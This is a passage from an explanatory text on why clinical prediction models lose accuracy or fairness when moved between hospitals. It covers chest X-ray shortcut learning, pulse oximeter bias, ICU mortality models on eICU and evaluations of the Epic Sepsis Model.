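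The same thing can happen inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of machine was a clue to the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

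Part of the difference between the hospitals may have come from how the X-rays were labelled rather than from the patients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two hospitals. A network that learns to recognise the hospital may therefore also learn its labelling standard.

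### The same reading with a different meaning

Pulse oximeters are an example of a measurement that works differently in different people. The device clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate the blood's oxygen saturation, and skin pigment affects the light. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests from the same patients at nearly the same time. At one American hospital, when the oximeter showed 92–96%, which looks acceptable, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of comparisons for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In a second group, from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

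If X contains the reading but not skin colour, P(Y|X) differs between the two groups. Suppose four in five training patients are White. For a reading in this range, a model would learn a risk of dangerously low oxygen of

0.8 × 3.6% + 0.2 × 11.7% = 5.2%

which is less than half the risk for Black patients. Equal numbers would raise the prediction to 7.7%. That is still too low for Black patients and is now more than double the risk for White patients. No ratio of training patients makes one number correct for both groups. The model needs either a better oximeter or information about skin colour.

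The oximeter also produces conditional shift between hospitals. Skin colour has the same role here as frailty did earlier, so a model from a hospital with few dark-skinned patients will underestimate the risk at one with many. Sjoding and colleagues' percentages are only a rough guide to the size of that error, because recorded race is an imperfect substitute for skin colour and their comparisons include only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test.

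### Medical foundation models

Recent imaging models often start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from many images. Its encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. A hospital can leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on those numbers, which raises the question of whether the patients in the encoder's original training data still matter.

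Comparisons of existing foundation models have produced conflicting results. *From Embeddings to Accuracy* (2025) reports minimal differences between men and women for several classifiers built on one encoder. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) found a large gap in one version of the MedCLIP model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alerts that are true, was 71.1% for young men and 52.0% for young women. Another model, GLoRIA, had much more even scores, between 47.1% and 50.9% in every group, but its highest score was slightly below MedCLIP's score for young women.

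In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained some encoders on 180,300 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's collection, with its natural mix of patients, and others on a subset with 5,576 X-rays from each of five racial categories. They then trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings, with the same alert threshold for all patients, and measured the **false positive rate**, the share of X-rays without the finding that trigger an alert.

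Balancing the encoder's training data made no visible difference to the gap in false positive rates between racial groups. Within a hospital, the median gap between the highest and lowest group rates was 8.9 percentage points for encoders trained on the natural mix, 9.6 for those trained on the balanced mix, and 9.3 for an encoder with random weights. The gap must therefore come from something other than the encoder's training. Lotfinia and colleagues did not balance the data used to train the classifiers on top of the encoder, so the experiment does not show whether doing so would have helped.

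Within the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the 117 models built on public encoders had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks X-rays with a finding above those without it. But the difference in false positive rate was significant for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. Groups with lower false positive rates also tended to have more missed findings. Among patients under 40 in Boston, the typical model falsely flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays without the finding, compared with 28% for White patients. It detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients.

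Correct predictions can produce this pattern. The patients of hospitals A and B, from the earlier example, could be two groups in one hospital, with a model that predicts every true risk exactly and raises an alert at level 1 and above. The groups' AUROCs would be 0.64 and 0.68. Their false positive rates would be 37% and 76%, and their sensitivities 59% and 92%, only because one group has more high-risk patients. Lotfinia and colleagues sensibly suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, but equalising the rates in this example would mean alerting doctors to some patients and not to others with the same risk.

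The results also don't prove that the models rank every race equally well. At the Boston hospital, the median difference in AUROC was 0.060, but a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before correcting for testing many models. The study does give a good reason to analyze hospitals separately. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could be mistaken for a difference between races.

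### For and against balancing

The best argument for balancing the training data is that it can help the scarce group with little harm to the majority. In the sex-ratio experiment, replacing half the men with women did not detectably worsen the model's performance for men. Estimates improve quickly with the first few hundred patients and slowly after that, so adding an X-ray from a scarce group usually helps more than adding one from a common group. Balancing outcome rates between groups also removes the clue that Zech and colleagues' networks used. Of the five, only the network trained on equal pneumonia rates did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

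A training set can be balanced by recruiting more women, which adds information, or by discarding men's records, which removes it. Lotfinia and colleagues' balanced subset contained only 15% of the X-rays in the full training set, because the size of the smallest racial category limited how many X-rays the others could contribute. Weighting keeps every record but reduces precision, as described earlier.

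Balancing the training data may also be the wrong goal. A model that cannot fit each group separately predicts best on average when the mix of groups in its training data resembles the mix among the patients it will be used on. If 80% of the target hospital's patients with the X-ray finding are women, the best single prediction is 18%, but training on equal numbers of men and women gives 22.5%. Balancing is not always necessary either. Raumanns and colleagues cite a commercial skin-cancer network whose accuracy did not differ significantly between the sexes, although its training images came mostly from men. Its training set was large, however, and may still have included enough women.

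Some differences in accuracy between patient groups remain whatever the mix of patients in the training data. Raumanns and colleagues also trained networks on mostly younger patients, mostly older patients and an even spread of ages. In all three cases the results were most accurate for the youngest patients, perhaps because lesions on older skin are harder to tell apart. Balancing the training data can't make a diagnosis easier or make an oximeter reading mean the same thing for every patient.

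In their UK Biobank experiment on smoking, Dockès and colleagues also tried removing the influence of age from the data altogether. They subtracted from every measurement the part that age could predict, and the predictions got worse for every combination of model and age group. Age affected both the measurements and the outcome, so subtracting its effect removed useful information.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

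Developers can also train a model to reduce differences between groups without changing who is in the data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether those reductions hold when the model is used at another hospital. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. For diseases, they defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of cases the network missed.

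The methods narrowed gaps between patient groups when the test data came from the same source as the training data. For an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 and over and those aged 18–40, and several of the methods closed it while keeping a similar AUROC. Resampling to give scarce groups more weight helped in some cases.

Yang and colleagues then applied the networks to a combined set of X-rays from five other collections. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but their fairness gaps in Boston were a much less reliable guide to their gaps elsewhere. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have the largest gaps elsewhere, and in 3 others the correlation was positive but weak. The correlation was 0.98 for age gaps in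 detecting fluid around the lungs, and −0.50 for gaps in detecting collapsed lungs when patients were grouped by sex and race.

One network was trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no abnormality. On Stanford patients, it wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On Boston patients, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between the sexes.

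A change in patient mix alone could cause such differences, even if every prediction were correct. If a model is chosen for its small gap in Boston, the gap may be small partly because the model happens to suit Boston's patients.

Yang and colleagues found that networks whose internal features encoded the least information about a patient's age, sex or race had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than networks chosen for their small gap where they were trained. This fits the idea that group membership can be a shortcut, like the metal token. But the advantage is an average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and patient grouping, so it does not guarantee a small gap at any particular hospital.

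Among the networks trained to recognise normal X-rays, those with smaller differences in error rates between age groups tended to have larger differences in calibration (correlation −0.85). When groups differ in their underlying risks, a model generally cannot have equal error rates and equally good calibration in all of them. A hospital therefore has to decide which it needs, and there is a strong case for calibration if the model's predicted risks guide treatment.

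In later work, Lotfinia and colleagues kept each model and its threshold the same at every site, but their results also varied by site. The difference in false positive rate between men and women was significant for 93 of 117 models in Boston, 46 of 54 at a Spanish hospital, and none of 54 at the NIH. The NIH test set had a quarter as many patients as Boston's, so some real differences there may have gone undetected.

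## Models tested on the stored records of other hospitals

Yang and colleagues ran their networks, unchanged, on X-rays from other hospitals. Most research on transfer uses the same design but does not alter the training data first. Researchers train a model on the records of one or more hospitals, run it on the stored records of others, and compare its predictions with what happened to those patients.

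This design takes little effort because the patients' outcomes are already known and each hospital can serve in turn as the source. It cannot show what would happen in use, where doctors may act on a prediction and so change the outcome, and where nobody has cleaned the data first.

The size of the drop depends on the baseline. The usual baseline is the model's score at its own hospital, but this comparison mixes errors in the predictions with differences in how predictable the patients are. A model trained on the target hospital's patients is a better baseline, because both models are then tested on the same people. Even then, a gap may come from a change in P(Y|X) or in recording, the wrong model form, or too few similar patients at the source hospital. The methods described earlier for splitting a loss would help to separate these causes, but few of the studies below used them.

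### Deaths in American intensive care

eICU is a public database of about 200,000 intensive-care stays in 2014 and 2015 at 208 American hospitals, all in the same telemedicine programme. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used 50,106 of these stays from the 46 hospitals with at least 500 suitable ones. They trained a logistic regression at half the hospitals to predict death in hospital from 82 features, most of them measured on the first day. Its AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation at the training hospitals and, on average, only slightly lower at the other half. At individual hospitals it ranged from 0.688 to 0.933.

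They also divided the number of deaths at each hospital by the number the model predicted. This ratio was 0.998 at the training hospitals and between 0.56 and 1.43 at the others. If the hospitals differed only in patient mix and the model was correctly specified, every ratio would be 1 apart from chance. At the smallest hospitals, with 500 patients and about 35 deaths, chance would typically move the ratio by 0.17 and the AUROC by 0.04. Chance could explain the AUROC of 0.933, but it is a less likely explanation for the AUROC of 0.688 and the ratios of 0.56 and 1.43, so the hospitals probably also differed in care, recording or unrecorded illness.

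Even so, the imported model ranked patients better than local models. At the largest test hospital, number 73 in the database, its AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.614 for a model trained on 200 of that hospital's own patients and 0.796 for one trained on 2,400. The pattern was similar at two other hospitals. As the theory allows, training on many patients from somewhat different hospitals can produce a better model than training on a few local ones.

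Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested how well a model developed at one hospital performs at others. They drew 1,631 patients from each of the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays and fitted a logistic regression for each hospital, using the 14 features of SAPS II, an established severity score. They then tested each hospital's model on the other nine hospitals. The median AUROC was 0.801, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.78 and 0.83.

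A model's AUROC changed by a median of −0.018 between the hospital where it was developed and another hospital, with the middle half of the changes between −0.065 and +0.032. Differences in patient mix can raise or lower the AUROC, but these effects roughly cancel in the median because every hospital was both a source and a target. Using another hospital's model instead of an equally small local one therefore probably lowered the AUROC by about 0.02 in a typical case. Much of the variation around that figure may come from differences in how hard the patients were to rank.

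The model from hospital 73 lost a median of 0.087 when it was tested on other hospitals' records. This comparison alone doesn't show that the model transferred badly, because hospital 73 had a much lower death rate than the others, and its patients may simply have been easier to rank.

The decline in calibration was clearer. Singh and colleagues measured the **calibration slope**, which relates the observed log odds of death to the predicted log odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low. The median slope at the new hospitals was 0.853. Roughly half of the shortfall from 1 was apparently already present at the original hospitals, since moving to a new hospital lowered the slope by a median of only 0.074. Most of the models were trained on data that included between 60 and 140 deaths, and a model fitted to so few tends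 to exaggerate the differences in risk between patients.

When Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals into four American regions, the losses in performance almost disappeared. The median change in AUROC between regions was −0.001, and the median calibration slope was 0.968. They attribute this to the pooling, but each regional model was also trained on 5,000 patients, three times as many as each hospital model, and a larger sample alone would have improved the slope.

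### Which features differed, and the part played by race

Singh and colleagues found that the distribution of the data differed between every pair of hospitals, but the size of the difference was only weakly correlated with the loss of AUROC or calibration. A weak correlation is expected if a change in P(X) is often harmless, although a crude measure of difference would also weaken the correlation.

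They then used an algorithm to look for links between variables that remain when other variables are held fixed. All 14 features and the death rate varied with the hospital, but only seven features were directly linked to it: age, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory measures. Race, which they added for this analysis, was also directly linked to the hospital. It was directly linked to nine of the clinical features, including blood pressure and whether the patient had come for planned surgery, and four of those nine were also directly linked to the hospital.

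Singh and colleagues infer that the relation between features and death learned at one hospital will not hold at another. The links show a difference in P(X), which does not establish this. As with frailty, P(Y|X) would differ only if race, or the social conditions and treatment it stands for, also predicted death among patients with the same record.

They also compared the share of deaths that each model missed among African American, Hispanic and Asian patients with the share it missed among all others. The median gap was 9 percentage points in tests between hospitals and 4 in tests between regions, and it did not always favor the same group. Chance could account for most of this. In Johnson and colleagues' sample from the same database, 18% of patients belonged to the three minority groups. At that share, a hospital with 1,631 patients would have only about 20 deaths among them. If a model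 missed 30% of deaths in both groups, chance alone would produce a typical gap of about 8 points at a hospital and 5 in a region. Checking each group separately is still sound advice, but a hospital may need many more deaths than this for the check to be informative.

### The same patients, two models

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues compared data from more varied sources, namely a Dutch database, a Swiss one, a Boston hospital's records (MIMIC-IV) and eICU. They converted 334,812 stays to a common format and trained neural networks to predict death in intensive care, as well as kidney injury and sepsis within six hours.

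Performance usually fell when a network was applied to data from another source. The largest fall in AUROC, 0.21, was for kidney injury, when the Dutch model was applied to eICU. The model scored 0.885 on Dutch data, so it must have scored about 0.675 in eICU. A model trained on the three sources other than eICU scored 0.804 there. At least about 0.13 of the fall was therefore due to the Dutch model rather than to eICU's patients being harder to predict.

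Two explanations remain. Kidney injury may relate to the recorded features differently in the Netherlands, or the Dutch data may contain too few patients like those in the American data. In the Dutch database, 72% of stays were surgical, compared with 19% in eICU.

Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting how well a model trained on the target's own data would do. For each outcome, the table compares transferred models with local ones at the sources where local models had the highest and lowest AUROC.

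| Outcome and place of test | Trained there | Trained on the other three sources | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Boston | 0.861 | 0.833 | −0.028 |
| Death, Switzerland | 0.842 | 0.791 | −0.051 |
| Kidney injury, Netherlands | 0.885 | 0.856 | −0.029 |
| Kidney injury, Switzerland | 0.826 | 0.683 | −0.143 |
| Sepsis, Boston | 0.816 | 0.787 | −0.029 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 | −0.030 |

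In most rows, the imported model's AUROC is about 0.03 below the local model's, close to the figure from single American hospitals. Comparing a model only with its own score on its home data can hide this loss. The eICU sepsis model's AUROC was 0.02 higher on Boston's records than on its home data, but still more than 0.05 below that of Boston's own model.

Training on several sources usually did about as well as training on the best single source, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which source will suit it best. However, the pooled models often overestimated risk, so the target hospital would still need to recalibrate them even if they ranked patients well. Outcome rates also varied across the sources. Kidney injury, for example, affected 18.6% of the Dutch stays and 41.7% of the Boston stays, and Rockenschaub and colleagues cannot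 tell how much of the difference is due to the patients and how much to the quality of the records.

They also tried five training methods designed to favour relationships that hold at every source. None consistently beat ordinary pooled training. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it at all three other sources. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) reports better results on nine databases with a different method, which penalises errors that vary systematically between sources. The gains were largest at the hospitals least like the training data.

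### Patients unlike the training data

A model's average performance at a hospital also hides the difference between patients who resemble the training data and those who don't. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) scored each patient's similarity to the training data. They studied 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter, and used logistic regression to predict death within 30 days. They tested on each hospital in turn, using data from the other four for training.

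To measure similarity, they used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on the source's patients reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error measures dissimilarity. The source can share the autoencoder without sharing its patients' records.

They judged the predictions by the **Brier score**, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. At four of the five hospitals, the score differed from the score at the training hospitals. When they weighted each target hospital's patients to resemble the training patients, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four. This is fairly direct evidence that patient mix explained most of the loss at those three.

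The gap persisted at the remaining hospital, number 5, where mortality after weighting was 2.8%, compared with 3.4% at the training hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore suggest that P(Y|X) may differ there. That is possible, but the difference amounts to about ten deaths among 1,672 patients, which chance could easily produce.

The Brier score also rose with dissimilarity at every hospital. At hospital 4 it rose gradually, then sharply among the most dissimilar tenth of patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the model becomes unreliable for such patients and propose withholding its predictions for them. But the Brier score, like the log loss, is worse for patients whose outcomes are less certain, even if every predicted risk is correct. Its expected value is then 0.029 at a 3% risk and 0.09 at a 10% risk, so the most dissimilar patients may simply have been sicker.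 Checking calibration among these patients would show whether the predicted risks were less accurate for them, though hospital 4 had only about 78 deaths across its ten groups.

Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, measured calibration. They predicted whether bowel cancer that had spread to the liver would return within five years of surgery, using patients from six hospitals in America, Europe and Japan. Five hospitals supplied patients treated with surgery alone, and five supplied patients who also had chemotherapy. The average gap between predicted and observed risk tended to be larger when two hospitals' data were less alike, with rank correlations of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 with chemotherapy.

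Their measure of likeness combines the features with the outcome, so it cannot separate covariate shift from a change in P(Y|X). Including the outcome also makes the result partly automatic, because a model from a hospital where most cancers return will tend to be miscalibrated at one where few do. The difference in recurrence rates alone predicted calibration about as well as, or better than, the full measure (0.80 and 0.74).

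Among patients treated with surgery alone, the cancer recurred within five years in 78% at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore and 38% at Graz in Austria. Models trained at Johns Hopkins had an average error of nearly 35 percentage points at Graz. If they overestimated the risk of almost every patient there, their predictions averaged about 73%. Differences in the recorded features would then account for only about 5 of the 40 points between the hospitals. The other 35 may come from unrecorded features of the cancer, different care or different follow-up. Part may also come from poor estimates, since the models learned from only 157 patients.

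Those models had errors below 10 points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where recurrence was about as common as at Johns Hopkins. If Bertsimas and colleagues had tested them only there, the models would have looked generally reliable. A model from Graz was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic but still of little use for choosing patients for chemotherapy. It gave almost everyone a risk between 20% and 45%, and using it was hardly better than treating everyone.

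### The same patients, different measurements

Patients and what is recorded about them both differ between hospitals. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, kept the patients the same and changed only their records by deleting measurements.

Pike trained three models on 7,762 intensive-care patients in Boston to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. The simplest model used mainly the latest value of each measurement. The second also used trajectories, such as whether blood pressure was rising or falling. The third added observation patterns, meaning when and how often staff had taken each measurement. Pike tested all three on 21,682 later patients in Boston and on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals.

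Trajectories reduced the log loss by 0.014 in both Boston and eICU. Observation patterns reduced it by a further 0.006 in Boston but had no clear benefit in eICU, where the change was +0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to +0.004). When every hospital counted equally, observation patterns made the predictions slightly worse. As in the lactate example, how strongly a test indicates that staff are worried depends on the hospital's routine.

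Models trained on eICU did benefit from the patterns. They still benefited when Pike tested them on the Boston records, even with the training sample cut to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that training on many hospitals teaches a model which patterns mean the same thing at every hospital. The two databases also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of hospitals.

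Pike got a cleaner result by deleting measurements from eICU records. On the complete records, the local model with observation patterns had a log loss 0.004 lower than the model without them. When Pike randomly deleted three-quarters of the measurements, its loss was 0.005 higher than the other model's, and when Pike deleted the last 12 hours, it was 0.018 higher. The patients and their outcomes were the same, but a sparse record, previously a sign that the staff were not worried, now reflected only the deletions. When Pike retrained both models on records thinned to a quarter, the advantage of about 0.004 returned, so the thinned records still held enough information, but its meaning had changed. Real hospitals do not skip measurements at random, so these numbers do not predict the loss at any particular hospital.

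Pike's main results also allow a rough estimate of how much patient mix contributed to the drop in AUROC. The model with trajectories had an AUROC of 0.870 and a calibration slope of 1.28 among the later Boston patients, compared with 0.819 and 1.15 in eICU. If the predicted log odds are roughly normally distributed, about half of the difference in AUROC comes from a narrower range of predicted risks in eICU and half from a weaker relation between predictions and deaths. The narrower range need not mean that the eICU patients were more alike, because sparser records would also push the predictions closer together.

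A difference in how hospitals record data can look like covariate shift. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, a change in P(X) seemed to have reduced a readmission model's accuracy by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the target hospital's patients. The researchers then found that patients' previous encounters had been counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected this feature, the loss attributed to P(X) was no longer statistically significant.

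### How much the patient mix explains

Patient mix explains most of the loss in performance at three of the Dutch heart-valve hospitals, but perhaps an eighth of the loss between Johns Hopkins and Graz. The two studies used different measures, so these figures are not directly comparable. Other differences between the studies should also affect how much patient mix explains. The Dutch hospitals are in one country and report to one registry, which gives every feature a common definition. The cancer centres are on three continents, and their models have few features that could explain a very large difference in recurrence.

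When the comparison used the same patients, the loss in ranking was often small, about 0.02 or 0.03 of AUROC. The predicted risks could still be badly wrong, as they were for the 23 heart models. Johnson and colleagues' model ranked patients well on average, but some hospitals had only slightly more than half the deaths it predicted.

Most of the models that transferred well predicted death, which every hospital records in much the same way, and were trained on data from many hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which researchers struggled to find parts of eICU where ordinary models failed, and suggest that with so many hospitals in the training data, at least one usually resembles the target. The eICU hospitals' shared telemedicine programme may also have made their records unusually alike.

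*External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* reports on a model trained on data from many hospitals to predict whether children in hospital would need intensive care. The model did very well on separate data from many institutions but much worse at one particular hospital. The researchers then trained new models at that hospital with the same method and data elements, and these performed very well. The features were therefore informative there, but their relation to the outcome was different. The researchers think this was probably because admission to intensive care depends on free beds, available nurses and the hospital's own rules as well as on how ill the child is.

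## Sepsis alerts observed in use across hospitals

The tests on stored records mostly used data that researchers had selected and cleaned. A commercial product has to work with whatever a hospital's staff enter, often at hundreds of hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used example, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. It is made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software.

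Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature and keeps the weights small during training to avoid fitting noise. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. The weights were the same at every hospital, but each hospital chooses its own threshold, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

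### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, using data from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, which supplied none of the training data.

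Wong, Otles and colleagues studied 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. It correctly flagged the other 843, a positive predictive value of 12%. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of those 843, so the alert could have sped up treatment in about one in 38 flagged hospitalisations.

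The Michigan researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently, and the patients in their data may well have differed too. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. Hospitals bill differently, and doctors sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria close to those of two federal agencies. Singh does not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that it used a different definition. A model can correctly predict which patients will be billed for sepsis and still be wrong about which ones meet clinical criteria for it, even among the patients it was trained on.

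Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics for patients they already think are infected, so an order is good evidence of sepsis but comes too late for an alert to be much use. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters. They represented each of 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan by the model's highest score before a cut-off time, and changed only the cut-off.

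| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. At least one of them came before the sepsis criteria in 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis. A record that stops after a few hours contains fewer results and fewer chances of a high score, which may explain part of the fall to 0.47. Even so, the first two rows differ by 0.25, more than the gap between Epic's figures and the 0.63 at Michigan.

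This makes the fall to 0.63 poor evidence of covariate shift, because relying on doctors' orders would have been a weakness at Epic's three original health systems too. It does not prove that timing caused the gap, since Epic's evaluation used yet another rule for the onset of sepsis. Measuring how much the move to Michigan reduced the model's performance would require testing version 1 at the original three systems with Michigan's definition and timing.

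### Nine hospitals in one network

Comparing hospitals that use the same definition of sepsis avoids much of this problem. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared version 1 at nine hospitals in one American network, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital, shown here in order of how common sepsis was.

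| Sepsis rate | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Every hospital had at least 33,000 encounters, so chance explains very little of this variation. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. But the link with the sepsis rate depends mostly on the last two of the nine hospitals. Without them, the correlation between the two rows weakens from −0.80 to about −0.2.

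Label shift alone cannot explain the pattern, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. If the model's predicted risks were correct at every hospital, the difference between hospitals would be covariate shift, and the AUROC would be lower where patients' risks were more alike.

At the two hospitals with the most sepsis, that explanation would require patients to have very similar risks. By the formula given earlier for a model with correct risks, an AUROC of 0.54 at a sepsis rate of 12% means that the risks of two random patients differ by only 1.7 percentage points on average. A large hospital's patients are unlikely to be that similar, so version 1 was probably ranking many of them wrongly.

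One possible reason is the form of the model. A logistic regression that only adds up separate effects gives an abnormal blood count the same weight in a patient with leukaemia as in someone who was healthy the day before. If version 1 has no terms for combinations of diagnosis and blood count, its errors will be worst at hospitals with many cancer patients. The patient mix would then matter because the model has the wrong form, as with the straight line fitted at hospital A. Differences in when doctors order antibiotics could have the same effect, and the AUROC does not show which explanation is right.

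### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, so it can represent combinations of features, and each hospital can fine-tune it by updating its parameters on the hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to Epic's own figures, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

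The researchers evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, starting the day each system switched it on. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one tertiary centre, a hospital that receives complicated cases from elsewhere. Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth contributed one safety-net hospital, which serves many patients who cannot pay. All four used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

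| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Median stay | 22 hours | 30 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Sepsis incidence | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis beginning in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
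| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan's PPV follows from three other numbers in its column. Of every 1,000 encounters, 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of those, or about 25. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. So

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 13%

This is hardly better than version 1's 12% in 2021, but the comparison is misleading. The specificity was 0.83 both times, and version 2 caught 60% of the cases where version 1 had caught 33%. The PPV stayed low partly because fewer encounters in the new study involved sepsis. (The two studies also defined sepsis differently.)

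MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest PPV because sepsis was much less common there than at Michigan. An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 15 at MetroHealth and 3.5 at Michigan. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, the PPV there would be 39% instead of 20%. Michigan's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of only 6% at MetroHealth's incidence.

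These figures count each encounter once. Wong, Currey and colleagues also evaluated every score as a separate prediction of sepsis within a fixed time. By that measure, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them much more accurate.

### Reading the thresholds

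The thresholds for the same sensitivity, which ranged from 14 to 37, would differ between hospitals even if every score were a correct risk. In the invented example of hospitals A and B, an alert at a risk of 40% catches 75% of the cases at B but only 28% at A, where most cases occur in patients at lower risk. To catch at least half the cases, A has to alert at 15%. The same score may also correspond to different risks at different hospitals, because fine-tuning gave each site its own version of the model.

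The spread of thresholds is therefore compatible with covariate shift. It still matters in practice, because Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

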